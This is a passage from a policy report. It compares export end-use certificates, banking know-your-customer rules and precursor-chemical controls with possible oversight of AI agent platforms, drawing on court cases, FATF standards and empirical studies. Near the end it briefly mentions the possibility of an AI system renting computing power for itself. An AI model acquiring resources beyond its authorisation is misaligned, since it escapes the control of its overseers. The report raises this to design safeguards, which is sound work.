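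The largest case began in March 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the indictment accuses three people of conspiring to send China $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. One of the accused co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. The system relies on the seller to question the buyer, so if the charges are true, the usual safeguard failed because a senior person at the seller was helping to deceive everyone else.

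These cases show that a false end user can get very large orders through. They can't establish how many chips reach China illegally, since they include only the schemes investigators found.

### How is access to an agent different?

Access to an agent is easier to supervise than a shipped server in some ways and harder in others, depending largely on where the agent runs. Many customers use agents on the platform's own computers, but some install a model on their own systems, which is closer to buying a server.

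| | Shipped server | Agent hosted by the platform | Model installed by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can see afterwards | Little or nothing | Requests and actions | Often nothing |
| Whether the supplier can withdraw it | No | Yes, at once | Only by withholding later versions |
| How the customer can pass it on | By shipping it or letting others connect to it | By sharing a password or reselling access | By copying the files or letting others connect to it |
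| What an inspector can find on site | The server and its serial number | Almost nothing | The installed model and perhaps its logs |

A platform that hosts agents can stop misuse more easily than an exporter can. If the security-testing firm attacks a company that never hired it, the platform can cut off the firm's access the same day, whereas the seller of a server would have to ask a foreign government to seize it.

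But the firm could also resell its access in seconds, with no lorry, customs form or freight agent to raise suspicion. An inspector who visited its office couldn't tell from the desks and laptops whose systems the agent had attacked. Chips leave more physical evidence. The US government's 2025 guidance on AI chips treats it as a red flag if a data centre can't show that it has the power and cooling to run them.

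An agent's purpose is also much less stable than a server's. A server in a hospital will probably do similar work next month, but the security firm gives its agent a new target with every instruction. A certificate signed in January can set general limits, such as testing only systems whose owners have agreed, but it can't describe a job that the firm accepts in March. US export controls have traditionally treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export, although the government issued an export directive on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

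### A buyer that refused the limits

When a government attaches conditions to an export licence, the buyer can't negotiate with the seller to remove them. Anthropic instead tried to set end-use limits on its Claude models by contract with the US military.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the background in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had been using versions of Claude made for national security work. The usage policy for these versions allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them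 but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company set the limits because it knew how the models fail, not to second-guess military operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

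The Pentagon thought a private company should not have a veto over lawful military action. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also said Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it would have to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system, commanders can't be sure the system will work when they need it.

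On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that a dissatisfied government could decline to buy Claude without making a declaration that damaged the company's reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

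Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the relevant statute allowed. The court noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with believing the company was a saboteur. The court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

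On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) voted two to one to uphold a separate designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This case concerned a 2018 supply-chain law, while the California case concerned an older one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

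The majority's reading of the law is open to dispute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggest that the law was meant for other threats. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably do so.

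The courts also emphasised different kinds of influence that a supplier can have over its model. The California court found that once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut down the model. Each new version also had to pass security testing and independent evaluation before the military used it. The appeals court gave weight to the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Both descriptions can be accurate, because training continues to shape what a model does after its supplier no longer has access to it.

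Anthropic's limits therefore had the main weakness of an unchecked end-use certificate. The company could write the limits into a contract and train Claude to refuse some requests, but it could not find out whether the Pentagon was keeping to them. Hosting the model itself would have let Anthropic watch and intervene, but a customer that distrusts a supplier's influence over an installed model has even more reason to reject a model that the supplier can switch off. The travel agency and the retailer would have to accept a platform's terms or go elsewhere, but governments and very large companies can demand different terms. Their uses of agents may also be among the most dangerous.

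## What do know-your-customer rules achieve in banking?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their customers, monitor how they use their accounts and report anything suspicious. The main aim is to stop money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. Banks are a closer parallel than exporters for companies that host AI agents, because a bank handles its customers' payments and can compare them with what the customers said they would do, while an exporter usually can't track its goods after the sale.

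### From opening an account to reporting a suspicion

Suppose the travel agency from the earlier example opens an account with an American bank.

1. The bank checks the agency's registration documents and identifies its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. This normally means anyone with at least a 25% share, plus one person who runs the business.
2. The bank rates the risk that the agency will launder money. It asks what the agency sells, which countries it pays and how much cash it handles.
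3. If the risk is high, the bank looks harder. It might ask where the owners got their money, or require a senior manager to approve the account.
4. Software compares the agency's payments with the pattern the bank expects and raises an alert when they differ. An employee then looks for an innocent explanation.
5. If there isn't one, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Banks must generally do this for suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and they may not tell the customer.
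6. The bank keeps its records, usually for five years, so that investigators can trace the money later.

The bank doesn't have to prove that anyone committed a crime. Secrecy stops a launderer from moving the money before the police act, but it also prevents an honest customer from correcting a mistake.

*Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) traces these duties to a 1970 law that made American banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Banks resisted a duty to investigate their customers until Congress imposed one after the attacks of September 2001. Scrutiny of banks also pushed dirty money towards other businesses, such as money-transfer companies. Congress tightened the rules for those businesses in 1994, but Judge and Kashyap report that they are still supervised much less closely than banks.

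### When a bank serves another bank's customers

Suppose an importer in Samoa wants to pay a manufacturer in Texas in dollars. The importer's bank has no branch in the United States, so it sends the payment through an account it holds at a bank in New York. This is called correspondent banking. The New York bank is the correspondent, the Samoan bank is the respondent, and the correspondent moves money for an importer it has never dealt with. A model provider is in much the same position when an agent platform sends it requests from deployers.

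In a nested relationship, other banks reach the correspondent through the respondent's account, which lengthens the chain. If a small bank in Tonga used the Samoan bank's account in New York, two banks would stand between its customers and the correspondent. A payable-through account shortens the chain by letting the respondent's customers use the correspondent account directly, for instance by writing cheques on it.

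| Arrangement | What the correspondent should know | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correspondent account | Who owns the respondent, what kinds of customers it serves and how well it controls them | A platform passes its customers' requests to a model |
| Nested relationship | All of that, plus which other banks use the account, where they operate and how the respondent controls them | A platform resells access to a second platform |
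| Payable-through account | Who ultimately uses the account, with details of individual customers available on request | A deployer sends requests straight to the model through the platform's account |

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards. FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) states that a bank providing services to another bank, called the respondent, does not have to vet the respondent's customers. For example, a New York bank that handles payments for a Samoan bank does not have to investigate an importer who banks there. Some banks had concluded that they did have to vet every such customer, and this confusion was one reason they were ending correspondent relationships.

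But it does have to investigate the Samoan bank. CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 13* reproduces the standard, which requires a correspondent to understand the respondent's business, reputation and supervision, assess its controls against money laundering, get senior management's approval and settle which bank is responsible for what. According to the 2016 guidance, the correspondent should confirm that an independent auditor tests the respondent's controls. For a riskier respondent, it might also interview compliance staff or visit the respondent's offices.

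The correspondent then watches the account. If the importer usually pays $20,000 a month and suddenly sends $400,000 to an unknown company in Delaware, the New York bank should ask the Samoan bank about it, for example how long the importer has been a customer, where the money came from and how the two companies are connected. These questions concern one payment, so they fall well short of vetting the importer. If the Samoan bank is slow or evasive, the New York bank may report its suspicions and reconsider the whole relationship. FATF advises trying milder steps, such as refusing certain types of payment, before closing the account.

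This division of work makes sense because the Samoan bank can meet the importer, while the New York bank can see patterns across all the respondent's payments. Its weak point is that a correspondent is supposed to look for nested relationships the respondent hasn't disclosed, but payments can arrive in a form that hides them. AMLP Forum describes guidance from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, on the similar problem of payment firms that bundle many customers' transfers into one. A model provider has the same difficulty when a platform sends every customer's requests through a single account.

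FATF has kept this approach. It last amended its standards, FATF (2012), in June 2026. According to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026), that amendment changed the rules on terrorism sanctions to allow for humanitarian aid. FATF's list of amendments includes none to Recommendation 13, and supervisory guidelines published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) still cite the 2016 guidance.

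A model provider could copy most of the procedure. It could ask what kinds of customers a platform serves, test the platform's controls and demand an explanation when one deployer's agent starts scanning thousands of computers. But a respondent bank normally has a licence, a government supervisor and an auditor who knows what to test. FATF forbids dealings with shell banks, which have no real presence or supervision anywhere. An agent platform needs no comparable licence, so a model provider would often be the only outsider examining its controls.

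### How many reports do investigators use?

American banks and other firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious-activity reports in 1996, by Judge and Kashyap's count, and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Some of the growth reflects more fraud, better detection software and wider duties. Some may be defensive, since a regulator is more likely to punish a bank for a missing report than for an unnecessary one. Judge and Kashyap couldn't separate these causes.

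The best-known figures on what happens to suspicious-activity reports come from the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group. *Getting to Effectiveness* uses 2017 data from 19 large banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up with the bank on a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, law enforcement contacted them about roughly one alert in 600.

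The lobby group wants lighter duties, and the 4% figure understates how much investigators use the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. They and other authorised users searched it 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. The IRS (2026), the US tax agency, found that 11.7% of its criminal investigations that year began with a report from a bank or another business. In nearly 80% of the investigations, the main subject appeared in a suspicious-activity report. The 11.7% figure is more informative, because a report about a suspect may not have helped the case.

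Better data exist on large cash transaction reports, which banks must file even without suspicion. GAO found that investigators opened about 5.4% of the 167 million filed in fiscal 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's main portal. Opening a report doesn't prove that it was useful, and some agencies search the data on their own systems instead. Yet 91% of the agencies surveyed considered these reports important. Counting opened reports also leaves out one benefit. Officials explained that criminals split up their deposits to stay below $10,000, which gives banks something suspicious to report.

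Nobody knows how many convictions the system produces overall. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that the government had no complete data on the results of its money-laundering investigations, and that between 2% and 10% of users had answered FinCEN's satisfaction surveys. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that police approval is weak evidence that the system works, because police will always value more information. It also argues that searches of people's financial records should require a warrant.

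### How much criminal money do the rules stop?

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives the harshest estimate, concluding that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to the figures behind this estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion a year of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol warned that the underlying data were too poor for a definitive finding.

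Judge and Kashyap cite other low estimates, 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol, the EU's police agency. They consider these figures a sign that the system could do much better, but they also explain that a capture rate is a poor measure of success, because nobody knows how much criminal money exists and the rate leaves out crime that the rules deter.

The capture rate, the share of laundered money that police seize, can be the same whether know-your-customer rules are fairly successful or almost useless. Suppose criminals would launder $4 trillion a year if banks didn't check their customers, and the rules deter $1 trillion of that. If police seize $3 billion of the remaining $3 trillion, the capture rate is 0.1%. It would also be 0.1% if the rules deterred nobody and criminals had only ever wanted to launder $3 trillion.

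Comparing seizures with compliance costs is similarly flawed, because seized money is only one of the benefits. Bank records also help prosecutors convict people, tax authorities find hidden income and governments enforce sanctions. Judge and Kashyap conclude that the rules are clearly better than having none but achieve much less than they could. That seems the fairest reading, though it leaves open whether the benefits justify the cost.

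There is some direct evidence that launderers respond to the rules. The study *The effect of anti-money laundering policies* found that criminal networks used more foreigners and companies after the EU announced a stricter directive in 2015. The directive may have made laundering harder, or criminals may only have become better at hiding. Either way, interception rates would not show this change in behaviour.

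*Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) describes field experiments in which banks often failed to screen customers as the law required. Some of the poor results of know-your-customer rules may therefore come from weak compliance, which stricter enforcement could improve, rather than from the design of the rules.

Compliance is expensive, and it takes up a larger share of small firms' spending. A survey cited by Judge and Kashyap put the worldwide cost of preventing financial crime at $274 billion in 2022. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 American banks and credit unions, whose direct compliance costs ranged from $14,000 to $21 million a year. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Imposing the same duties on agent platforms would probably favour the large ones too.

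### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

TD Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, and its parent company pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in October 2024. Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement awards* puts the criminal penalties at more than $1.8 billion. Regulators' fines brought the total to about $3.1 billion.

According to prosecutors, the bank's automated monitoring system did not cover 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. It left out domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and several other kinds of payment. Managers knew about some of the gaps but kept compliance spending flat. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, and one of them gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

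Most of the customers' payments never went through the software, so they did not need to evade it. An agent platform could make the same mistake by reviewing the emails its agents send but not the code they run. Each check could still work well and produce reassuring reports. A regulator would have to ask what share of activity the checks covered, and at TD Bank the answer would have exposed the problem years earlier.

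FinCEN also honoured investigators in the TD case for their use of financial reports, so the reporting system helped expose a bank that had neglected its own reporting duties.

### Who loses access to banking?

A bank can avoid the risk of penalties by refusing to serve a whole class of customers, whether or not they have done anything wrong. FATF calls this de-risking. Suppose a bank earns $30,000 a year from a money-transfer company and spends $40,000 checking it. The bank will close the account even if it is certain the company is honest. A possible fine gives it another reason to do so.

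Banks file no suspicious-activity report on most of the customers they consider high-risk. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, banks classed about 2.36 million customers as high-risk, and a median of roughly 6% of them were the subject of a report that year. At that rate, a bank that dropped all its high-risk customers would lose about 16 without a report for every one with a report.

Correspondent banks have ended many of their relationships with other banks. Rice, von Peter and Boar, researchers at the BIS, found in 2020 that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. KYC rules don't explain all of that decline, because low profits also contributed. The link to KYC rules was clearer in February 2015, when Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of companies that sent money to Somalia. The bank had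 handled most such transfers from the United States, and its regulator had recently ordered it to improve its controls. Many Somali families depended on that money for food and rent.

Charities have also had trouble with banks. The Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profit groups, pointed out that FATF's 2016 guidance did not address these problems. Its survey, published in 2017, found that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had problems such as delayed transfers and higher fees, though closed accounts were much less common. FATF's president acknowledged in 2025 that people without access to banking are mostly not higher-risk, according to AML Analytics' *FATF publishes new guidance on financial inclusion and AML/CFT measures* (2025).

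The 2016 guidance describes a "cascade" of de-risking, in which respondents close their own riskiest accounts to satisfy their correspondents. If a model provider threatened to cut off any platform with a dishonest customer, platforms would probably drop small security-testing firms first, including the honest ones. De-risking can also defeat the purpose of the rules, because customers who lose their accounts may turn to channels that nobody monitors.

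*No Country for Dirty Money* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) uses the staggered dates of FATF's country inspections to estimate the wider economic effects of stricter standards. Trade between countries fell by 4% on average, but foreign direct investment rose by 8%. The fall in trade was much smaller where trading partners had similar rules.

Limited accounts can reduce the damage. Singapore has "limited purpose" accounts for higher-risk people who lack standard identity documents. An agent platform could similarly let a new customer draft emails and compare fares while withholding tools for attacking computers. American regulators may also make penalties less likely. Under a rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April, a bank that had properly established its anti-money-laundering programme would face certain actions only for the most serious failures in running it. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN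 proposes reforms to AML/CFT program requirements* reports that FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. The rule would give banks less reason to drop honest customers out of fear, though a careless bank might also escape punishment for longer.

### What banks have that AI companies lack

Payments are fairly easy to compare because each has a sender, a recipient, an amount and a date. FATF's Recommendation 16 sets out which details banks must pass on with a payment. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026) reports that a revised version, due to take effect by the end of 2030, clarifies each institution's role in the payment chain and adds checks for misdirected payments. Agents' records have no common format. One job may involve thousands of commands, and the most important fact, such as whether a client agreed to a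 security test, may not appear in any of them.

American banks can also legally share their suspicions with one another. FinCEN counted more than 7,200 financial institutions registered to do this in fiscal 2025, and over 65,000 suspicious-activity reports, only about 1.4% of the total, mentioned such an exchange. Under a separate scheme, investigators can ask thousands of institutions at once whether they hold accounts for a suspect. They made 1,065 requests that year and received more than 64,000 positive responses. AI companies can voluntarily warn one another about a customer, but no comparable law sets out what they may share or protects them if they are wrong.

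Finally, banks have a central authority to report to, FinCEN, which can combine one bank's suspicions with another's and pass the result to the police. It also belongs to a network of 182 national financial intelligence units, which helps when money crosses a border. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's rapid-response programme. Foreign partners froze about half of that and returned $95.5 million. If two agent platforms each noticed part of an attack by the same fake security-testing firm, each could close the firm's account and call the police. But no public authority is responsible for collecting both reports and recognising that they concern the same firm.

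## What do controls on precursor chemicals achieve?

A precursor is a chemical with lawful uses that people can also turn into an illegal drug or an explosive. Factories, farms and hospitals need most precursors, so governments can't ban them. Instead, governments list a small number and control who buys those. A chemical supplier therefore needs to question only the customers who want a listed chemical, whereas a bank has to watch every account.

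### The 1988 drug convention

The worldwide rules for drug precursors come from Article 12 of the United Nations (1988) convention against drug trafficking, which has 191 member states. The convention divides the chemicals into two tables. Table I mainly contains chemicals that become part of the finished drug, and Table II mainly contains solvents and acids with much wider lawful uses. The two tables together held 51 chemicals by December 2024, according to *Precursors* (2025), a report by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the independent body that monitors the UN drug treaties.

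Before the Board recommends a new listing, it has to consider how widely industry uses the chemical and how easily both lawful users and traffickers could switch to another. These criteria favor listing a chemical that traffickers depend on and few others want over listing a common solvent.

Governments must monitor the companies that make and distribute the listed chemicals. They may license those companies and stop them from stockpiling more than normal business requires. Manufacturers, traders and retailers must report suspicious orders to the authorities, such as a small paint shop asking for ten times its usual amount of solvent. For Table I chemicals, an importing country can also demand notice of each shipment before it leaves.

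National laws add their own thresholds. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* describes a 2005 US law that lets customers who show identification buy up to 9 grams a month of pseudoephedrine, a methamphetamine precursor found in some cold medicines. Other rules depend on the destination. In September 2026 China raised the number of chemicals that need an export permit for the United States, Mexico and Canada from 16 to 18, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). China also requires permits for 41 chemicals going to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, but not for the same chemicals going elsewhere. Limiting the rules to certain destinations spares most trade from paperwork, though a trafficker could try to send the chemicals through a third country.

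### How does notice before export work?

The Board has run PEN Online, a system for these notices, since 2006. Suppose a German company sells two tons of a Table I chemical to a medicine factory in Chile.

1. The German company tells its own authorities who the buyer is, how much it has ordered and when the goods should arrive.
2. The German authorities enter these details in PEN Online.
3. The Chilean authorities check that the factory exists, has any licence it needs and could plausibly use two tons.
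4. If they object, Germany can stop the shipment. If they don't reply, it can usually go ahead.

Governments send 30,000 to 35,000 notices of planned shipments a year. In a July 2025 presentation, INCB counted about 500,000 notices since the system's launch and said that recipients had viewed 85% of them, so roughly 75,000 were never opened in the importing country. For 2025, UN News (2026) reports more than 34,000 planned shipments and over 190 participating countries and territories, but INCB's own report counted only 145 countries that used the system regularly.

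The Chilean officials also need to know how much of the chemical their country's industry needs. INCB found that only 84 governments included estimates for pseudoephedrine and a related precursor in their reports for 2023, and some of the estimates it holds are more than ten years old. An official without a recent estimate can confirm that the buyer exists but can't easily tell whether the order is too large.

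The system stops some shipments. United Nations in Ukraine reported that in March 2025 it prevented the diversion of three tons of a fentanyl precursor, which the Board estimated was enough to make at least 1.4 tons of the drug. The chemical had come under international control only three months earlier. Notices also cover far more trade than American officials' visits to buyers of controlled technology, and they arrive while the goods can still be stopped at the border. But they mostly test whether an order looks plausible on paper, so a real factory that secretly resells part of its stock could pass.

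### The EU's rules on explosives precursors

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) is the closest legal model for agent platforms because it places duties on every business in the supply chain, including online marketplaces that never own the goods. It has applied since February 2021.

The regulation has two lists of chemicals. Private individuals can't buy those on the restricted list above a set concentration unless their country runs a licensing scheme and grants them a licence. For example, anyone can buy the weak hydrogen peroxide sold for bleaching hair, but the concentrated form is restricted. An authority deciding on a licence considers why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. Anyone can buy chemicals on the second list, but sellers have to report suspicious purchases.

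| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Makers, wholesalers and shops | Tell business customers that a product is restricted; train sales staff; check who is buying restricted chemicals and why; report suspicious transactions within 24 hours |
| Online marketplaces | Tell their sellers about these duties and help ensure that they carry out the checks; have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions; report them within 24 hours |
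| Professional buyers | Prove their identity and trade; state the intended use; report significant losses and thefts within 24 hours |

A textile company that orders concentrated hydrogen peroxide has to give the seller proof of its representative's identity, along with the company's address, registration number, line of business and intended use for the chemical. The seller then judges whether the use fits the business, as bleaching cloth would for a textile company but not for an accounting firm. The seller keeps the company's statement for 18 months and needn't ask for another for a year unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones.

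This is a small-scale end-use certificate, with the useful addition that sellers must report suspicious orders. A seller may refuse an order it considers suspicious, for example because the customer wants an unusual combination of chemicals, but must report it to a national contact point within 24 hours whether or not the sale goes ahead. The contact point can then link one person's attempts to buy from different shops, much as FinCEN can link reports from different banks.

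Marketplaces get some protection in return. Under the regulation's preamble, they don't have to monitor everything on their sites, and if their procedures were reasonable, they aren't liable under the regulation for missing a suspicious sale. A similar rule could suit an agent platform, which also can't examine everything its customers do.

Marketplaces matter because sellers can use them to get around other controls. Closing a chemical company's website, for example, does little if the company can still advertise on a marketplace. *The Storefront Loophole* (Latham, 2026) found that marketplaces registered in the United States still carried advertisements from Chinese chemical companies that the US government had sanctioned or indicted, or whose websites it had tried to seize.

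### Did the controls reduce drug use?

The best evidence comes from the United States, where the government shut down suppliers that were diverting methamphetamine precursors in mid-1995. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared prices, medical records and arrests before and after the shutdown. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to the drug fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35% and use among people under arrest by 55%. Hospital admissions for heroin and cocaine didn't change, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the results.

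The market recovered quickly. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their old levels within 18 months. Property and violent crime never fell substantially. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the disruption to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and doubt that governments could repeat it for drugs with more scattered suppliers (conclusion quoted by the Shostack + Friends Blog, 2009).

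Limits on retail sales did much less. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing methamphetamine precursors. They capped how much a customer could buy and moved the products behind the counter, and most also required identification. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) used the laws' different starting dates to separate their effect from national trends.

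The researchers estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36% and production capacity by about a quarter. Having fewer laboratories is a benefit because they leave toxic waste behind. But the researchers found no rise in price and no fall in drug arrests or in positive drug tests at workplaces or hospitals. Users could apparently still get methamphetamine from elsewhere, especially Mexico. The restrictions also inconvenienced people with colds.

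Reviews of the wider research also report mixed results. In 2011 McKetin and colleagues examined ten studies of 15 interventions in North America. Seven of the interventions had reduced measures of methamphetamine supply or use, by between 12% and 77%. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray updated that review in 2025 with 26 studies of 37 interventions, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, and judged 14 of the interventions effective.

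| Target | Interventions | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Companies diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are small, and some of the successful retail laws reduced only the number of laboratories. Still, the pattern fits the two American studies. Controls worked best on suppliers that large producers depended on. They failed when they covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers or left producers another source. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules, for instance, traffickers seem to have bought their chemicals in neighbouring countries.

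The effects on methamphetamine usually lasted between four months and two years. Those on heroin and cocaine lasted longer, probably because producers of these drugs have fewer alternative chemicals and can't move as easily. The most impressive result followed a 2006 American rule on one chemical used in making cocaine. The price of cocaine doubled, the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, and some effects lasted at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues want independent confirmation of this, and suggest checking other countries' markets, which should show a similar disruption because their cocaine also comes from South America.

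None of the studies in the 2025 review covers fentanyl, and the latest intervention they examine dates from 2010. The review didn't cover explosives, where the effect of controls would be much harder to measure because bombings are rare.

### How do traffickers replace a controlled chemical?

When American law restricted one source of methamphetamine precursors, producers repeatedly switched to another that was still uncontrolled. As Dobkin and colleagues recount, a 1988 law controlled the main precursors as bulk powder but not as tablets, so producers switched to tablets. Congress then restricted some tablets and, in 1996, large retail purchases, but it exempted tablets in blister packs. Producers switched to those, and the states responded with the limits on cold medicines.

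Chemists can also create substitutes to avoid the controls. These "designer precursors" are close relatives of controlled chemicals and usually have no lawful use. In the year to November 2024, governments used the Board's incident-reporting system to share information about 147 chemicals, only 18 of which were under international control.

The 12% share counts types of chemical, not amounts, so controls could cover more than 12% of the trade. A low share could even be a sign of success, since traffickers have no reason to look for substitutes when the original is easy to buy. But it also shows that they have found many alternatives.

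The list of controlled precursors changes slowly. In March 2024 governments voted to control 16 designer precursors in two chemical families, and the decision took effect that December. Listing related chemicals together was sensible, because otherwise producers could have switched from one to another. But the trade was already large by then, and governments had reported seizing about 100 tons of chemicals from the two families.

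The Board also tries to act before a chemical is listed. It keeps a watch list and runs a voluntary version of its notification system, which 42 governments use for chemicals outside the tables. About 50 countries have placed some of these chemicals under national control, but suppliers in other countries can still sell them freely.

### Which parts of an agent could a platform restrict?

An agent platform could similarly leave most uses alone and restrict a few capabilities, tools or volumes. The travel agency could compare fares and send itineraries without answering any questions. The security-testing firm would have to identify itself and state its purpose before its agent could attack outside systems. Trusted-access programmes, which give vetted customers capabilities withheld from the general public, already follow this approach. Restricting only a few uses also avoids much of the work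 of investigating everyone.

Volume limits would help against some kinds of misuse. If a platform let new customers send 100 emails a day, a fraudster who wanted to send 20,000 would need 200 days or 200 accounts. Opening many accounts is like sending several people to buy cold medicine to get around purchase limits, and the platform could counter it by looking for accounts that share a payment card or a list of targets.

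A monthly limit in grams makes sense for cold medicine because a person with a cold needs only so much. No quantity of agent use separates safe customers from dangerous ones in this way. An honest security firm may need to test thousands of computers, while a criminal may need only a few dozen commands to rob one hospital, so a volume limit could stop the firm and miss the criminal.

Software also isn't used up. A laboratory that makes drugs every week has to keep buying chemicals, and each purchase is another chance for somebody to notice. A criminal who has downloaded a model can use it indefinitely without contacting the supplier again, although a platform can still cut off an agent it hosts.

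It is also harder to say what belongs on a control list for AI agents than on one for chemicals. A laboratory can test whether a barrel contains a listed chemical, but an agent's ability to break into computers is closely tied to its ability to find and fix software faults, which many honest customers want. Any tiered scheme for agents would have to define its tiers by what an agent can do in tests, because a list of product names would soon have the same gaps as a list of individual chemicals.

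The most serious problem with applying similar controls to AI is that free substitutes exist. People can copy an open-weight model for free, whereas even a designer precursor has to be manufactured and shipped, and customs officers can seize it. Restricting an ability that open-weight models already have would mostly inconvenience honest customers, much as the limits on cold medicines did.

The restrictions would achieve more if only a few companies could supply the ability, as in 1995. The effect would probably be temporary too, but a delay may help more in computer security than in the drug trade. When methamphetamine returned to the market, its users were as vulnerable as before. If criminals had to wait six months for an agent that could find a certain kind of software flaw, software companies could use a similar agent in the meantime to find and fix many of those flaws.

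None of this would help the retailer's rejected job applicants, because an agent needs no rare ability or unusual tool to rank them unfairly.

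## How well can AI companies check who their customers are?

AI companies have begun to copy the first step of banks' know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which is to find out who the customer is. In AI, the idea started with cloud companies, which rent out the computers that other firms use to train and run models.

### From cloud computers to AI models

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but not from renting them over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting, partly because American cloud companies would lose business. They also thought renting was easier to control than selling, because a cloud company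 can cut a customer off at any time.

The duty would apply above a threshold of total computing operations. Cloud companies could calculate the total from their billing records, which already show how long each customer uses the chips, without reading anyone's data. Egan and Heim designed the scheme to find companies that train powerful models, so it wouldn't cover the security-testing firm from the earlier example, which uses a model somebody else trained. Egan and Heim also raised the possibility of an AI system trying to rent computers for itself, and wanted cloud companies to confirm that a real legal entity stood behind each account.

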